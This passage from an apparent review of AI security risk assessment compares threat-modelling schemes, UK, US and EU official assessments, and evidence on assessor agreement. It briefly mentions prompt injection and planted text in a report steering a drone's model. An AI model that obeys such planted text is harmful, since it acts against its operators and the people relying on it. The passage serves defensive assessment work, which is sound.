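The five components are only one possible set of rows. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz use five layers: user interface, application, model, infrastructure and data sources. They combine these layers with STRIDE-AI, an adaptation of STRIDE, which programmers have long used to sort threats into six kinds. (An earlier method by Mauri and Damiani has the same name.) Foundjem and colleagues divide assets into data, software, storage, system and network, and place the model under data.

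Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use eight types of asset:

- inputs
- outputs
- details or explanations of outputs, such as confidence scores
- datasets
- model parameters
- the criteria for testing or monitoring the model
- the results of those tests
- *hyperparameters*, the settings that developers choose for the model, its data and its training

The schemes differ most in what they leave out. This table places three findings about the drone in each, as far as the published descriptions allow:

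| Scheme | Planted text in a report | Engineer sees only a summary | Thief takes the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five components | Data | People | Physical environment |
| Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's layers | Application or data sources | No clear place | No clear place |
| Foundjem and colleagues' levels | Data | No clear place | System |
| Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' assets | Inputs | No clear place | Dataset, if the drone stores photographs |
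| OpenClaw surfaces | Text that the model reads | No clear place | No clear place |

The comparison favours the five components partly because two of the findings concern people and buildings. Other findings would favour the Intel list. Its authors point out that test results are valuable to an attacker because they show where the model fails, and an assessor who files everything under "data" could easily forget to protect them. (The printed examples of testing criteria merely repeat those for inputs, so a reader has to supply better ones.)

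The Intel method also makes it easier to assess a newly published attack. With a catalogue such as ATLAS, the assessor takes one attack at a time and searches the whole system for places where each step would work. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues instead record once what each weakness would let an attacker do to each asset. The assessor then compares the requirements of each new attack with that record. A company that buys its model can state its assumptions about the supplier in the same terms, for example that no outsider can contribute to the training data.

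A security assessment can combine these schemes. The electricity company could keep the five components as rows, because they show which staff should make a repair, and label each finding under data or software with an asset type.

### Official assessments

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) divides vulnerabilities by the phase of a system's life: design, development, deployment and maintenance. Grant Thornton, an accountancy and consulting firm, and Manchester Metropolitan University prepared the assessment from published research and a few interviews. It lists 32 vulnerabilities and labels each as specific to AI, general to software, or both. Dividing them by phase helps in deciding when to act, since it's cheaper to design an approval screen well than to replace it later.

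The assessors refused to rank the 32 vulnerabilities because they thought a ranking would be subjective and found no research to base one on. They also assessed each one without considering how it relates to the others. Both decisions are honest, but the resulting list doesn't show a company how the vulnerabilities connect or which ones matter most. Some entries, including "insider threats" and "model stealing", are threats rather than vulnerabilities. A system's owner can't repair an insider threat, but could repair a vulnerability such as an administrator account that never expires.

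The US Department of Defense's guide (DoD, 2025) sets out more of a procedure. It matches threats at each stage of a system's life with security controls from an existing government catalogue, and relies heavily on ATLAS for the threats. Staff first draw an *authorization boundary* around the infrastructure that runs the model. An official must authorise everything inside that boundary before the system operates, and the owner needs an agreement for each connection to a system outside it.

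The model is assessed separately, and the results go into the file that the official reviews. Adding a model to an approved system typically doesn't require a new authorisation, but DoD tells staff to scan for vulnerabilities and insecure code each time. If the addition changes the system's risk, the official should decide again whether to authorise the system. When administrators repair the infrastructure, somebody has to retest the model in case the repair changed how it works. Staff must also review the controls at least once a year.

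This is a sensible way to do the ninth step without rebuilding the whole map every week. For the drone, a new version of the model would require retesting the 0.05 figure and retracing every path that passes through the model, but not inspecting the depot again. A company can also miss a change that nobody announces. DoD notes that a model's attack surface depends partly on when it stops learning. If the drone's model retrains itself on approved orders, any order the engineer approves by mistake becomes training data.

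The guide offers best practice that the department's organisations can adapt. In September 2025 the department announced a new approach to cyber risk that emphasises automation and continuous monitoring, as Friedman (2025) reported in *Pentagon launches new cyber risk management approach focused on speed, continuous monitoring*. The department now calls itself the Department of War, and its online library lists the AI guide under the new name, so the guide appears to remain in use.

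Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz write as though the Act's duties for these systems already applied. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

### Do assessors agree, and do maps predict attacks?

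A ranking is of little use if another competent assessor would produce a different one. On a scale from 1 to 5, even a one-point disagreement can change the risk level. If two assessors both give the drone path an impact of 4 but rate its likelihood 2 and 3, their scores are 8 and 12, which makes the risk medium in one report and high in the other. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that their scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement, and they plan a study with several assessors.

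von der Assen and colleagues tested agreement about threats, though not about scores. Four experts, three in security and one in data science, drew up a threat model for a healthcare platform and found 44 threats. Seven people with no security expertise then used the tool on the same platform, and the experts judged the results. Four of the seven found all the relevant threats: two data scientists, a software graduate and, to the researchers' surprise, a pharmacist.

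That is a decent result for beginners, but the test was easy in some respects. The tool's database held 96 threats, including all 44 from the experts, so participants chose from suggestions instead of thinking of threats themselves. The researchers say users still had to discard less relevant threats, but they don't report how many irrelevant ones remained. With seven participants, the true share of people who would find every threat could be anywhere from about 18% to 90%. The paper's summary that participants "effectively identified all potential threats" doesn't fit the three who missed some.

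There is even less evidence that maps predict attacks. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz report that their method correctly predicted prompt injection as a critical risk for their chatbot. But prompt injection was already well known, and the same team made the prediction and assembled the test attacks. Two independent reviewers did, however, classify the chatbot's responses.

The OpenClaw grid gives a slightly better test. Three of its ten surfaces had no advisories in February, but each had at least one by April. Suwansathit and colleagues take this as confirmation that the grid covered the right places. It does show that a surface with no advisories wasn't necessarily safe. But the three surfaces received only six of the 280 new advisories, and a surface as broad as "the host computer's operating system" was likely to receive one eventually.

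As a modest test of its map and rankings, the electricity company could have two assessors score the same 20 paths independently, then discuss those on which they differ by more than one level. After each real incident or deliberate test attack, it could check whether the path was already on the map and where it ranked.
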